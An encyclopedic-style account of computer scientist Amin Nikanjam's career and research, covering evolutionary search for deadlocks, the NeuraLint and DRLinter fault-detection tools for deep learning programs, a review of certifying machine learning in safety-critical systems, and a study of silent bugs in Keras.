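# Amin Nikanjam: career, collaborators and research on the reliability of machine learning software

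## Education and research in Iran

Amin Nikanjam is a computer scientist who studies the reliability of software built with machine learning. He taught at two universities in Tehran, then worked at the University of Montréal and at Polytechnique Montréal, and later joined Huawei Canada. In his later work, he studies how to find faults in software whose behaviour is learned from data rather than written line by line.

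### Degrees, posts and a contest

Nikanjam earned a B.Sc. in software from the University of Isfahan in 2003, then an M.Sc. (2005) and a Ph.D. (2012) in artificial intelligence from Iran University of Science and Technology. He was an instructor there from 2008 to 2012 and became an assistant professor at K. N. Toosi University of Technology in 2013.

The first paper Nikanjam lists in *Publications and Presentations* is a 2005 conference paper on teaching a simulated soccer player to shoot. Two papers from 2006 and 2007 use classifier systems, which are sets of if-then rules that an evolutionary algorithm improves, to approximate mathematical functions. Adel Rahmani, of the same university, co-wrote eleven of the thirteen papers Nikanjam lists up to 2012, including these two.

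One of the eleven, *SHABaN Multi-agent Team To Herd Cows* by Rahmani, Saberi and colleagues (2009), lists Nikanjam fourth of six authors. It describes SHABaN, the Iran University of Science and Technology team in the Multi-Agent Programming Contest of May 2008. In each match, two teams of software agents shared a grid with a herd of simulated cattle, and the team that drove more animals into its own corral won. The SHABaN team tried out its strategies in NetLogo, a simulator for many interacting agents, alongside a basic implementation of its own. The official table in the Multi-Agent Programming Contest's *Agent Contest 2008* (2008) lists SHABaN third of seven teams, with 37 points and 373 cows. The winners, from Technische Universität Berlin, had 46 points and 643 cows. Two teams ranked below SHABaN caught more cows than it did, because points decided the ranking.

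Nikanjam published a second herding paper in 2011 with Vahid Rafe, who became more important to his research than herding was. It describes Galoan, a team from the Malayer branch of Islamic Azad University that came fourth of eight in the 2010 Multi-Agent Programming Contest. Nikanjam is the paper's second author, but the contest's *Agent Contest 2010* (2010) does not list him as a team member.

### The thesis: cheaper models for evolutionary search

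Nikanjam presented his doctoral thesis, *Enhancing the Efficiency of Model Building in EDAs*, in July 2012. An EDA, or estimation of distribution algorithm, is a search method that fits a probability model to its best solutions so far and samples new solutions from that model.

As Hauschild and Pelikan (2011) describe in *A Survey of Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, an EDA starts with a population of random candidate solutions, often strings of zeros and ones, and scores each with a fitness function. It selects the better ones, for instance the top half, and fits a probability model to them. Then it samples new candidates from the model, puts them into the population and repeats the process. A traditional genetic algorithm instead produces new candidates by combining parts of good ones and changing a few bits at random. Because an EDA draws its new candidates from the model, its results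 depend heavily on what the model can express.

The simplest model stores one number per position, namely the share of selected solutions that have a 1 there, and treats the positions as independent. The five-bit trap is the standard illustration of how this fails (it is a textbook case, and no finding of the thesis). Let *u* be the number of ones in a group of five bits. The fitness is

f(*u*) = 5 if *u* = 5, and f(*u*) = 4 − *u* otherwise.

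The best string, 11111, scores 5, and any other string with *u* ones scores 4 − *u*. If one bit is fixed and the other four are random, two of those four are ones on average. With the fixed bit at 0, the average score is 4 − 2 = 2. With the fixed bit at 1, the formula gives an average of 4 − 3 = 1, but one case in sixteen is 11111, which scores 5 instead of −1. This adds 6/16, raising the average to 1.375. So 0 looks better than 1 at every position, and an algorithm that evaluates each bit separately moves away from the best string.

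Hauschild and Pelikan ran this on a 50-bit string made up of ten traps, with a population of 100. With the model that treats positions as independent, the population was all zeros by generation 27, which scores 40 points out of a possible 50. With a model that treats each group of five bits as a single variable, the population converged on all ones in a little over 20 generations. They had given that model the correct groups, but on a real problem the algorithm has to learn which bits belong together.

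Learning the model takes the most computation. The Bayesian optimization algorithm, the EDA that recurs throughout Nikanjam's work, uses a Bayesian network as its model. This is a diagram with one node per variable, where an arrow from one node to another means that the probabilities of the second variable depend on the value of the first. There are 29,281 possible networks for five variables and about 4 × 10^18 for ten, so the algorithm cannot compare them all. Instead, it searches for a good one, and it repeats the search in every generation because the population has changed.

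Nikanjam and his co-authors tried to reduce the computation by looking at pairs of variables. The trap shows why pairs can be enough. If two bits of the same group are fixed and the other three are random, the average fitness is 2.5 when both fixed bits are 0, 1.5 when one of them is 1, and 1.25 when both are. If the two bits had separate effects that added up, the last figure would be 0.5. The gap of 0.75 shows that they interact. Two bits from different groups show no gap. Entering these gaps in a table with the variables along both sides produces a dependency structure matrix. For the 50-bit problem, the matrix contains ten blocks of five variables each, and finding them is a clustering problem.

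Yu, Goldberg and colleagues had already used clustering of this kind in a genetic algorithm in 2003, in *Genetic Algorithm Design Inspired by Organizational Theory*. Nikanjam, Sharifi and Rahmani (2011) contributed a new clustering algorithm and ran it before the evolutionary search started, so the search itself no longer had to build a model. The genetic algorithm then recombined groups of variables without breaking them up. Their analysis and experiments indicated that an accurate model requires O(*n* log *n*) fitness evaluations for *n* variables. Going from 100 variables to 1,000 therefore multiplies the number of evaluations by about 15, compared with about 100 for a method that evaluates every pair separately. Counting evaluations is appropriate when scoring a candidate is slow, but it does not measure the computing time of the clustering.

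A year later, Nikanjam and Rahmani (2012) applied the same idea to the Bayesian optimization algorithm itself in *Exploiting Bivariate Dependencies to Speedup Structure Learning in Bayesian Optimization Algorithm*. They measured which pairs of variables interact and used the result in every generation to guide how the algorithm learned the network. They could reuse the result because the problem's structure stays the same while the population changes. The algorithm still found the best solution in problems with several kinds of interaction, and building the model took much less computation.

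Pairs are not always enough, however. If the fitness depends only on whether three bits contain an odd number of ones, any two of those bits look independent of each other, so a table of pairs does not show the structure. It is hard to say in general how often practical problems behave like this. After his doctorate, Nikanjam continued to work on hard-to-learn structure in conference papers from 2014 and 2016 on what he and his co-authors call multi-structure problems.

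### Searching software designs for deadlocks

At Toosi, his main subject became search-based software engineering, which treats engineering tasks as searches for a good or a bad case, together with deep reinforcement learning for groups of agents, as Nikanjam writes in *About me*. The search work produced five journal papers between 2015 and 2019. In his *Publications* list, Rafe is an author of all five, and Einollah Pira, who finished a doctorate at Arak University in 2017, is first author of the four that followed the 2015 paper. Nikanjam is the last author on each.

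All five papers look for errors in a system before anybody builds it, and they describe the system as a graph transformation system, a formalism that Nikanjam later applied to neural network code. *Using Markov Chain Based Estimation of Distribution Algorithm for Model-Based Safety Analysis* (Pira, 2021) defines a graph transformation system as a type graph, a host graph and a set of rules. The type graph lists the kinds of node and edge that may occur. The host graph, built from those kinds, is the starting state, and the rules generate all the other states. Each rule replaces the pattern on its left side, which must be present, with the pattern on its right side. A rule may also have a forbidden pattern (a "negative application condition") that blocks it.

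Two processes that compete for two resources make a small example. Computer scientists usually tell it as philosophers who share forks, and Gabmeyer and Seidl, in *Lightweight Symbolic Verification of Graph Transformation Systems with Off-the-Shelf Hardware Model Checkers*, write it with four rules. The type graph has philosophers and forks, with edges for "left fork", "right fork" and "holds". In the host graph two philosophers, A and B, sit opposite each other and both are thinking. A's left fork is B's right fork, and the other way round. The rules are:

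- Get hungry: a thinking philosopher becomes hungry.
- Get left fork: a hungry philosopher gains a "holds" edge to the left fork. Forbidden pattern: somebody already holds that fork.
- Get right fork and eat: a hungry philosopher who holds the left fork takes the right one and starts eating. Forbidden pattern: somebody already holds the right fork.
- Release forks: an eating philosopher puts both forks down and goes back to thinking.

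Suppose A and B both get hungry and each takes the left fork. Nobody is thinking, so "get hungry" has no match. Both left forks are taken. Each right fork is in the other philosopher's hand, so the forbidden pattern blocks the third rule. Nobody is eating, so nobody can release anything. No rule applies, so the system is permanently stuck, which is called a deadlock.

In the dining philosophers problem, a person can find a deadlock between two philosophers on paper. Model checking automates the search with a program that generates every state the rules can reach and tests each one. If a philosopher can be thinking, hungry, holding one fork or eating, two philosophers have at most 4² = 16 combinations and twenty have at most 4²⁰, about a trillion. The forks rule some of these out, but the number of states still grows exponentially, and the program runs out of memory long before it has tested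 them all. *A Hybrid Approach for Reachability Analysis of Complex Software Systems* (Salimi, Soleimani and colleagues, 2025) describes the same growth with the number of rules as well as components.

The methods in these papers therefore search directly for a bad state instead of examining every state. The 2015 paper used particle swarm optimization, in which candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far. *Deadlock detection in complex software systems specified through graph transformation*, by Pira, Rafe and Nikanjam (2017), used the Bayesian optimization algorithm, which Nikanjam had worked with as a doctoral student. Here a candidate solution is a path through the states. In the encoding Pira describes, the string 1021 means taking transition 1 from the starting state, then 0, then 2, then 1. A path scores better when the states along it have fewer outgoing transitions,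 since a deadlock has none. The algorithm keeps the best paths, fits a Bayesian network to them, samples new paths from the network and stops when one of them ends in a deadlock.

Here the authors skipped the computationally demanding step of the thesis, learning the shape of the network. They fixed the shape in advance and learned only the probabilities. They tried three shapes: a two-node chain, a long chain in which each step depends on the one before it, and a long chain in which each step depends on the two before it. The two-node chain did best.

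In 2021 Pira replaced the Bayesian network with a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each step depends only on the step before it. Pira's stated reason was that the rules allowed in a state depend only on the rule just applied. Taken literally, this is wrong, as the example of the two philosophers shows. After A takes the left fork, A can take the right one, but if B takes the other left fork first, no rule can be applied, even though the last rule was "get left fork" in both cases. The assumption still evidently works as a rough guide to which rule tends to follow which, since the Markov chain was faster than the two-node chain in most of Pira's tests.

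The 2017 paper reports that the method was faster and more accurate than existing algorithms in most of the case studies with large state spaces. Pira's later paper gives timings for the two-node version from new runs on three test systems with deadlocks: the philosophers, a set of operating-system processes that compete for memory and devices, and readers and writers who share a book. Two of the other methods in the table are also by Pira, Rafe and Nikanjam. The data-mining method of 2016 explores a small model of the system completely and looks for patterns that carry over to the large one. The other, introduced in *Searching for violation of safety and liveness properties using knowledge discovery* in 2018, learns a Bayesian network from a small part of the large model's states. Beam search, an older technique, keeps only a fixed number of promising states at each depth. The times are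 in seconds, averaged over 20 runs.

| Test system | Bayesian optimization, two-node chain | Data mining (2016) | Learned network (2018) | Genetic algorithm | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 philosophers | 3.67 | 1.12 | 4.31 | 30.45 | 7.83 |
| 40 philosophers | 5.21 | 1.36 | 5.63 | none found | 18.36 |
| 100 philosophers | 54.28 | 3.84 | 29.34 | none found | none found |
| 20 processes | 0.83 | 21.34 | 163.41 | 12.43 | 8.30 |
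| 50 processes | 2.13 | 31.40 | 203.37 | none found | none found |
| 4 readers, 4 writers | 4.31 | 31.28 | 4.38 | 12.97 | 7.31 |
| 6 readers, 6 writers | 27.38 | 43.63 | 37.06 | 163.52 | 19.64 |

The Bayesian method beats the genetic algorithm in every test, and the genetic algorithm finds nothing on the larger models of dining philosophers and processes. Results against the other methods are mixed. Data mining is far faster than the Bayesian method on the philosophers, because a model with three philosophers already contains the pattern that causes deadlock in a model with a hundred, but it is far slower on the processes. It also fails on systems with infinitely many states, since it can't fully explore even a small model of them. Beam search does best on the largest readers-and-writers model. All the tests ran on one computer with 3 GB of memory, using settings Pira chose, so the large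 differences are more reliable than the small ones.

These searches can show that a design is faulty but not that it is sound, because a search that finds no deadlock may have missed one. Pira suggests treating the share of states explored as the probability that the property holds. This seems too generous, because the search follows promising paths and may visit the same state many times, so the states explored are not a representative sample of the rest.

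In their 2019 paper *Using Evolutionary Algorithms for Reachability Analysis of Complex Software Systems*, Pira, Rafe and Nikanjam extend the search from deadlocks to any state that an engineer can describe. They check a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens, by searching for a state in which it does. They propose an evolutionary algorithm for this search, then a version based on Bayesian optimization to improve its speed and accuracy.

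Rafe has continued this line of research without Nikanjam. In 2025, Salimi and colleagues, including Rafe, returned to particle swarms and added fuzzy rules that adjust the swarm while it searches. On complex models, their method took up to 49.86% less time than the plain swarm and 65.17% less than a genetic algorithm. The earlier methods they review include one that uses deep reinforcement learning to search for reachable states in graph transformation systems.

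## The move to Montréal and two tools that find faults in deep learning programs

Nikanjam moved from Tehran to Montréal, where he was an invited researcher at the University of Montréal and then a research associate at Polytechnique Montréal, the city's engineering school. He lists the posts in this order but without dates, and the member list of the SWAT Lab, his group at Polytechnique, doesn't give his start date either. He had joined Polytechnique by 2021, when one of his papers listed both Toosi and Polytechnique as his affiliations. His earliest papers in Polytechnique's publication database are from the same year.

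Foutse Khomh, a professor of software engineering, leads the SWAT (SoftWare Analytics and Technologies) Lab, which builds tools to assess and improve software, mainly AI-intensive and cloud-based systems. He completed his doctorate at the University of Montréal in 2011, according to his profile at Mila, Quebec's artificial intelligence institute. In February 2019, according to the lab's announcement, he received a research chair in quality assurance for machine learning software. Nikanjam also came to work on this subject.

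Houssem Ben Braiek, a doctoral student in the lab, finished his master's degree in 2019 and his Ph.D. in 2022, and both theses won awards. In 2019 he and Khomh published TFCheck, a tool that monitors a neural network during training and flags values that look wrong. TFCheck needs a program that runs, but many faulty programs crash before training starts. Ben Braiek and Nikanjam contributed equally to a tool that needs only the code.

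### NeuraLint: checking a neural network without running it

*Automatic Fault Detection for Deep Learning Programs Using Graph Transformations* (2021) introduced this tool as NeuraLint. Nikanjam was first author, followed by Ben Braiek, Mohammad Mehdi Morovati and Khomh. Morovati later led bug studies of his own.

NeuraLint examines deep learning programs, which define a neural network and the procedure by which it learns from data. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through an activation function, usually a simple curve. During training, a loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. With a library such as TensorFlow or Keras, a developer can write all this in a few dozen lines.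 Code that contains a mistake can still run but produce a network that learns badly.

NeuraLint first turns the code into a graph. It parses the Python file into a syntax tree, goes through it line by line and stores the values assigned to variables. When a line adds a layer, NeuraLint looks up the layer's type and settings, works out the shape of the data passing through the layer, and adds nodes and edges to the graph. It also adds nodes for the lines that set the loss function and the optimizer.

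A meta-model describes the parts that every deep learning program has and determines which nodes and edges its graph may contain. It divides a program into the architecture (the chain of layers from input to output), the learner (loss function, optimizer and settings such as the number of passes over the data) and the data, including the correct answers. The meta-model is the type graph of a graph transformation system, and the graph of each program is a host graph. Nikanjam had used the same formalism in Tehran to search for deadlocks.

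GROOVE, an existing program for running graph transformations, then applies 23 rules until none matches. In the deadlock papers, applying a rule moved a system into its next state. NeuraLint's fault rules match only where something is wrong, and applying one attaches a fault code to that part of the graph. NeuraLint then collects the codes and prints a description of each fault and its location. A run took about two seconds on average, almost all of it in GROOVE.

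Five of the rules concern wrong parameters or structure. One forbids giving all the weights the same starting value, because the neurons in a layer would then all learn the same thing. Four rules check that each layer receives data of a shape it can process. Another five cover misuse of the library, such as a loss function that does not suit the last layer. The other nine flag inefficient designs, such as a deep image network that shrinks its data after nearly every step and so loses detail too early.

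The ban on redundant activations shows how a rule becomes a graph transformation. An activation function squeezes numbers into a limited range, so a second one directly after it can't produce its full range of outputs. For example, the common function ReLU never gives a negative number, and a sigmoid, which normally gives values between 0 and 1, then gives only values of 0.5 or more. The transformation has three parts:

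- **Pattern to find:** a learning layer (one with weights), with two activation layers somewhere after it in the chain.
- **Forbidden pattern:** another learning layer on the way to those activations.
- **Change:** attach a fault node to the learning layer.

The forbidden pattern prevents a false alarm. In a normal network, a learning layer and its activation are followed by another learning layer with its own activation. Without the forbidden pattern, the rule would count both activations as belonging to the first layer.

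### A worked example from Stack Overflow

The paper's opening example is post 44322611 on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The user's program was supposed to tell apples from oranges, and its accuracy was low. It uses convolutional layers, which slide small windows called filters across an image, each filter learning to detect one feature. Nikanjam and colleagues point out three problems:

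- The last layer uses softmax, which turns the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1, but the loss function is binary cross-entropy. The authors call for categorical cross-entropy instead.
- The three convolutional layers have 224, 55 and 13 filters. The number should grow from layer to layer.
- The filter windows shrink from 11×11 to 5×5 to 3×3. They should stay the same size or grow.

The first problem is harmless in this program. Suppose an image shows an apple and the network gives "apple" a probability of *p*, which leaves 1 − *p* for "orange". Categorical cross-entropy is then −log *p*. Binary cross-entropy treats each output as a separate yes-or-no question and takes the average. The apple output contributes −log *p*. The right answer for the orange output is no, so it contributes −log(1 − (1 − *p*)), which is also −log *p*. The average is therefore −log *p*, so changing the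 loss function would not change the training. With three or more classes the two functions differ, and the warning is useful.

The third problem is a matter of preference, since AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image recognition contest in 2012, also shrank its windows from 11 to 5 to 3. Stack Overflow users instead advised the owner of the apple program to prune the network and switch to another optimizer. In their results, Nikanjam and colleagues therefore count their opening example as one missed fault and two new findings.

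### How well NeuraLint works

Tools of this kind are judged by their recall, which is the share of the known faults that they find, and their precision, which is the share of their reports that are real faults. Raising one tends to lower the other. For example, a tool that flags every line has perfect recall but very low precision.

Nikanjam and his co-authors first tested NeuraLint on 28 synthetic programs, which they made by putting faults into two well-known image networks, LeNet and VGG-16. NeuraLint caught the fault in every program. They had built one or two programs for each rule, so this result shows little more than that the rules work as intended. They describe the purpose of this test as debugging.

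The second test used 34 real programs, 26 from Stack Overflow and 8 from the code-hosting site GitHub. NeuraLint found 31 of the 44 faults that people had already reported in them, a recall of 70.5%. On Stack Overflow it found 20 of 26 faults in posts with an accepted answer and 6 of 8 in the others, but on GitHub it found only 5 of 10. It also reported 33 problems that nobody had mentioned, 29 of them design issues. The authors judged all 64 reports to be correct, a precision of 100%.

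The recall was measured on a very selective sample. Nikanjam and colleagues found 18 of the programs by searching Stack Overflow for the kinds of fault NeuraLint covers. For the other 16, they started with 1,415 samples from earlier studies and dropped those with faults outside the tool's scope, along with libraries and code for outdated versions. They estimate that the fault types in scope account for 51.7% of the faulty samples in a 2020 taxonomy by Nargiz Humbatova and colleagues. If NeuraLint found 70.5% of those and none of the rest, it would find about 36% of all faults. The GitHub figure suggests that even this is optimistic for professional code, which Nikanjam's team found more complex and more varied in its network designs.

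The perfect precision is weaker evidence than it seems. All 34 programs were known to be faulty, so the test could not measure how often NeuraLint flags a sound one. Two of the authors checked the additional reports and counted a report as correct if the program actually broke the rule. That is reasonable for a shape mismatch, because the program will crash. But several of the design rules are habits taken from successful image networks of the 2010s, such as a preference for one way of shrinking the data over another, and a program can work well without following them.

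Nikanjam and his colleagues acknowledge other limits. Static analysis can't detect faults that appear only at runtime, such as input data of an unexpected size. NeuraLint reads only TensorFlow and Keras code, and they wrote its parser mainly for TensorFlow 1.15. It covers networks in which data flow in one direction, particularly image networks, but not recurrent networks, which have loops.

### Independent comparisons

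Humbatova later led a test of NeuraLint against three other tools, published as *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024). The test used 22 faulty models, 13 in which a program had planted one fault each and 9 from Stack Overflow. Two of the other tools, DeepFD and DeepDiagnosis, train the model and look for suspicious patterns in the resulting numbers. The third, UMLAUT, also checks the code. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the study, added GPT-4, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in 2023. The last column of the table counts any fix that makes the model at least as good as the original fix does.

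| Tool | Recall | Precision | Recall with alternative fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| NeuraLint | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

NeuraLint's recall of 22% is far below the 70.5% in its own paper, and on the nine real programs it was 8%. Much of the gap comes from the choice of faults. Eight of those nine programs have a wrong learning rate, batch size or number of training passes, and NeuraLint has no rules for these. In three of the 22 models it could not process the optimizer, which Humbatova and colleagues counted as a failure. All of their models run but perform badly, whereas 15 of the 26 Stack Overflow programs in the NeuraLint paper crashed, often because of shape mismatches, which NeuraLint's rules catch well.

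The precision of 0.23 is also a harsh measure, because it averages over all 22 models and counts the ten for which NeuraLint reported nothing as zero. Of NeuraLint's 16 reports, 7 were correct, or 44%. In four of the models, NeuraLint reported a fault in the loss function where the official answer was an activation function. A developer can often repair a mismatch between the two by changing either one. If the comparison allows alternative fixes, all four reports count as correct and NeuraLint's average precision rises to 0.40.

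Even so, a precision of 0.40 is far below 100%, and the independent figures are a better guide for anyone choosing a tool. NeuraLint's main advantage was that it was fast and needed no training. It took 9 seconds per model on average, compared with 278 for DeepFD. However, Humbatova and colleagues had to edit the source code by hand to make NeuraLint run.

GPT-4 had by far the best recall, without any rules written for finding faults. It averaged 6.5 suggestions per program, some of them general advice, which makes high recall easier, but its precision was still higher than NeuraLint's. Memory of old Stack Overflow posts might have helped but is unlikely to be the main reason, since Kim and colleagues measured a recall of 0.62 on those posts and 1.0 on the planted faults.

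### DRLinter: faults in deep reinforcement learning

Nikanjam and the same three colleagues also applied the method to deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose actions by rewarding good outcomes. For *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021), they first had to find out what goes wrong in such programs, because they knew of no earlier classification of such faults.

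They collected material on four software frameworks: OpenAI Gym, Dopamine, Keras-rl and Tensorforce. A search of Stack Overflow returned 2,072 posts, of which 329 had an accepted answer. GitHub supplied 432 closed issues. Two authors labelled all 761 items, the others commented, and the team settled disagreements in a meeting. They threw out ordinary programming errors, bugs in the frameworks themselves and cases with an unclear cause. In the end they had 27 faults specific to deep reinforcement learning, which they sorted into 11 types and 4 categories:

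- **Interacting with the environment** (3 types), such as failing to notice that a round has ended.
- **Exploring the environment** (2 types): no exploration, or the wrong amount of it.
- **Updating the networks** (4 types), such as updating the wrong network or updating it at a bad frequency.
- **The output layer** (2 types): a wrong output, or a wrong activation function for it.

Stack Overflow post 47750291 is a clear example of "missing exploration". The user was training an agent, the part of the program that chooses actions, to balance a pole on a moving cart. The program used a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each possible action. The agent always took the action with the highest estimate, and its reward got stuck at a mediocre level. Early in training, the estimates are close to arbitrary. If the estimate for a good action is too low, the agent may never try that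 action and so never collect the experience that would correct the estimate.

The accepted answer added random actions with a probability of 2^(−*n*/30) in round *n*. The agent always acts at random in round 0, half the time in round 30 and a quarter of the time in round 60. By round 300, fewer than one action in a thousand is random, and the agent otherwise relies on what it has learned.

The classification divides 27 faults into 11 types, so it rests on two or three examples per type. To check it, the team e-mailed a survey to 210 people, and 11 developers and 8 researchers replied. Each type was familiar to at least seven of them (37%). Of the respondents, 89% had come across missing exploration, and 63% called it both serious and hard to fix. More than half had never seen two of the other types, a wrong output and a failure to move the environment on to its next state. The survey supports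 the view that these faults occur in practice, but its 9% reply rate is too low to show how common each one is.

DRLinter, the tool built on this classification, works like NeuraLint. It parses the code, builds a graph that fits a meta-model of deep Q-network programs, and has GROOVE apply one rule per fault type. Many of these faults are omissions, so the rules rely heavily on forbidden patterns, which must be absent for a rule to apply. For example, the rule for an environment that never advances attaches a fault code if a program initializes its environment but has no "step" node directly after the initialization.

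Nikanjam and his co-authors tested DRLinter on 21 programs. It caught the faults in all 15 synthetic programs, which they had made by inserting faults into a working solution to the pole-balancing task. On the 6 real programs, it had a recall of 75% and a precision of 100%. This is weaker evidence than the test of NeuraLint, partly because six programs contain few faults. The six also came from the collection that the team had used to define the fault types, and had served as models for the synthetic programs. DRLinter has therefore been tested only on faults that the team had already studied.

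DRLinter handles only deep Q-networks written with OpenAI Gym and TensorFlow, and Nikanjam and colleagues call its conversion of code into graphs preliminary. Its meta-model leaves out the neural network's layers. In one of the real programs, DRLinter found the badly chosen exploration rate but missed an unsuitable activation function, a kind of fault that NeuraLint's rules address.

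## Safety certification and bug studies with Florian Tambon and Mohammad Mehdi Morovati

NeuraLint and DRLinter look for previously described faults. At Polytechnique, Nikanjam also worked on the broader questions of how a third party could certify machine learning software and what bugs in such software look like in practice. Two of Khomh's doctoral students, Florian Tambon and Mohammad Mehdi Morovati, led these studies.

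Tambon studied engineering in France and Japan and began a Ph.D. at Polytechnique Montréal in September 2020 under Khomh and Giuliano Antoniol. The thesis is about how far methods for testing deep learning models can be trusted. According to Tambon's website, Tambon was later a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Luxembourg. Morovati tested software for the phone company MTN Irancell in Tehran before moving to Montréal, was a research intern at Ericsson in 2023–2024 and finished a Ph.D. in 2024. Polytechnique lists seven papers that Nikanjam wrote with Tambon, including two on code written by language models, and five with Morovati. All three worked on two of these papers.

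Nikanjam's *CV* lists his own post there as running from June 2020 to February 2025, with the dependability, certifiability and explainability of AI-based software as its theme. This is close to the theme of DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a joint French and Canadian project that both students belonged to. The Canadian funding came from the research council NSERC and the Quebec aerospace consortium CRIAQ, with Thales Canada, Bell Textron Canada, CAE and Bombardier as industrial partners. These companies make avionics, helicopters, flight simulators and business jets, and much of this work needs a regulator's approval.

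### Why learned software is hard to certify

Certification is written assurance by a third party that a product meets specified requirements. DO-178C is the main document for airborne software, and ISO 26262 covers the electronics and software in cars. Both require stricter checks when a failure could cause more harm.

One check from DO-178C shows why this suits hand-written code. Tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a cockpit program sounds an alarm if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. Three tests are enough: low with wheels up (alarm), low with wheels down (no alarm), and high with wheels up (no alarm). A tester can choose them by reading the rule in the code. The code of a neural network that learned the same rule from examples would consist of multiplications, additions and activation functions. Testing a single input would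 run nearly all of that code but reveal very little about how the network handles other inputs.

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on certifying safety-critical systems that use machine learning. Nikanjam is fourth of its ten authors. The paper uses the sine function to illustrate how learned software differs from conventional programs. A programmer can compute the sine by adding terms of the series *x* − *x*³/3! + *x*⁵/5! − …, with a provable limit on the error. After seven terms, the error is at most π¹⁵/15!, or about 0.00002, for any *x* between −π and π. A network that has learned the sine from sample points comes with no such limit. It may be accurate at the samples but wrong between them, and outside their range it may not continue the wave at all.

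A specification for learned software therefore has to cover the data and the training as well as the code, and the existing standards gave engineers no guidance on writing one. Tambon and colleagues also looked at two alternatives. ISO/PAS 21448, for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without any failure, such as when a driving assistant encounters a situation its designers never considered. This is closer to the problem, but they found no strict criteria in it for the typical weaknesses of machine learning. The US aviation regulator had proposed replacing DO-178C's detailed requirements with three broad properties. These were hard to enforce without a checklist, and few had adopted them.

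### What the certification review found

The team searched seven databases for papers published between January 2015 and September 2020. They got 13,464 results, most of them irrelevant. One was a thesis on network design whose author had "certified" writing it alone. They restricted the search to methods that could apply to transport, excluded hardware, security and privacy, and dropped papers that only improved accuracy. This left 217 papers, which they sorted into six areas:

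- Robustness: does the model still work on inputs unlike its training data, including inputs that an attacker has altered to cause a mistake?
- Uncertainty: can the model recognise when it is likely to be wrong, so that a backup can take over?
- Explainability: can a person find out why the model gave a particular output, for instance after an accident?
- Verification: can engineers prove that the output stays within safe limits for a whole range of inputs, or at least search systematically for failures?
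- Safe reinforcement learning: how can an agent that learns by trial and error avoid dangerous actions?
- Direct certification: what would a complete certification process look like?

Only 14 papers dealt with direct certification. The rest offered techniques that might contribute to it.

Only about a fifth of the datasets used in the experiments concerned driving or aviation. The most common were MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, which are general collections of images (MNIST consists of handwritten digits 28 pixels wide). Nearly three quarters of the papers used neural networks, although methods based on decision trees can do as well or better on data in tables.

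Tambon and colleagues also called for closer ties with industry. About 60% of the papers came from universities alone and 32% from universities and companies together, which is weak evidence of neglect. A better reason for closer ties is that companies have the realistic data that the experiments lacked. For the short term, the team recommended adapting methods to one company's constraints at a time, which they thought more realistic than a uniform standard.

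Their most important finding for certification is that researchers mostly studied the areas separately. An aircraft needs all of these properties at once, and they can conflict. A network that withstands deliberate attacks generally has to be larger, which makes it harder to explain. Combining safeguards doesn't always help. In one reviewed study, researchers produced inputs that fooled both attack detectors and detectors of unfamiliar data.

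One proposal in the review would avoid much of the difficulty by certifying only a monitor, which checks the learned component and switches to a safe fallback when necessary. But the monitor must detect unsafe predictions. Tambon and colleagues wrote that this requires a guarantee on how often it misses one, and that nobody had yet developed such guarantees.

In 2021 they wrote that no certification method for machine learning software existed. Standards bodies and regulators have issued more guidance since then. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, on functional safety and AI, which was still a draft when the review came out. As a technical report, it describes methods but doesn't set requirements. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles that supplements ISO 26262. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency extended its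 guidance in March 2024 from systems that assist a person to systems that work in a team with one.

### Silent bugs in Keras

Anyone who certifies a deep learning program also has to trust the framework it runs on. In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) searched Keras, the high-level part of TensorFlow, for silent bugs, which cause wrong behaviour without a crash or an error message. The two lead authors contributed equally, and the journal version appeared in 2024.

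They collected 1,168 closed bug reports from TensorFlow's GitHub page. Three reviewers judged each report independently, then discussed the cases on which they disagreed. They ended up with 77 bugs that were silent, reproducible and fixed, and rated each on a four-level scale of impact:

- Level 1, the display. In one case, a progress bar filled the screen with hundreds of thousands of equals signs.
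- Level 2, information about the model. Keras averaged the loss over batches of examples without considering their size. With a mean loss of 10 in a batch of two and a loss of 9 in a batch of one, it reported 9.5. The correct figure is (2 × 10 + 9)/3, or about 9.67.
- Level 3, the model's operation. One user set the learning rate to 0, which should have stopped all learning, but the optimizer went on changing the variable, from 0.90 down to 0.005.
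- Level 4, the model's results, which come out completely different from what they should be.

The study's opening example is rated level 4. A user trained a tiny network on four examples until it reached 100% accuracy and zero loss. After the user saved and reloaded the network, Keras reported an accuracy of 50%. Tambon and colleagues attribute this to changed weights and warn that the reloaded model would mostly give wrong predictions.

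The printed output suggests a milder bug. After reloading, the loss was still zero. This loss is categorical cross-entropy, so it is zero only if the network gives the right answer a probability of 1 for all four examples. The reloaded network therefore still got everything right, and Keras calculated the accuracy wrongly. Keras could have got exactly 50% by comparing each label (0 or 1) with both of the network's outputs (also 0 and 1), because one of the two always matches. On the study's scale, a wrong accuracy report belongs at level 2.

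Wrong calculations, for example of the gradients that determine how the weights change, did more damage. They made up 30% of the 77 bugs, and 13 of them reached level 4.

To check their categories, the team e-mailed a survey to 4,187 addresses, posted it on Reddit and received 103 answers. Among respondents, 73% considered silent bugs a bigger problem than bugs that crash or hang a program, and 76% found the impact scale relevant. Bugs in saving and reloading seemed the most severe, with 54% giving them the top score. The response rate was below 3%, and people who had lost days to a silent bug were probably more likely to answer.

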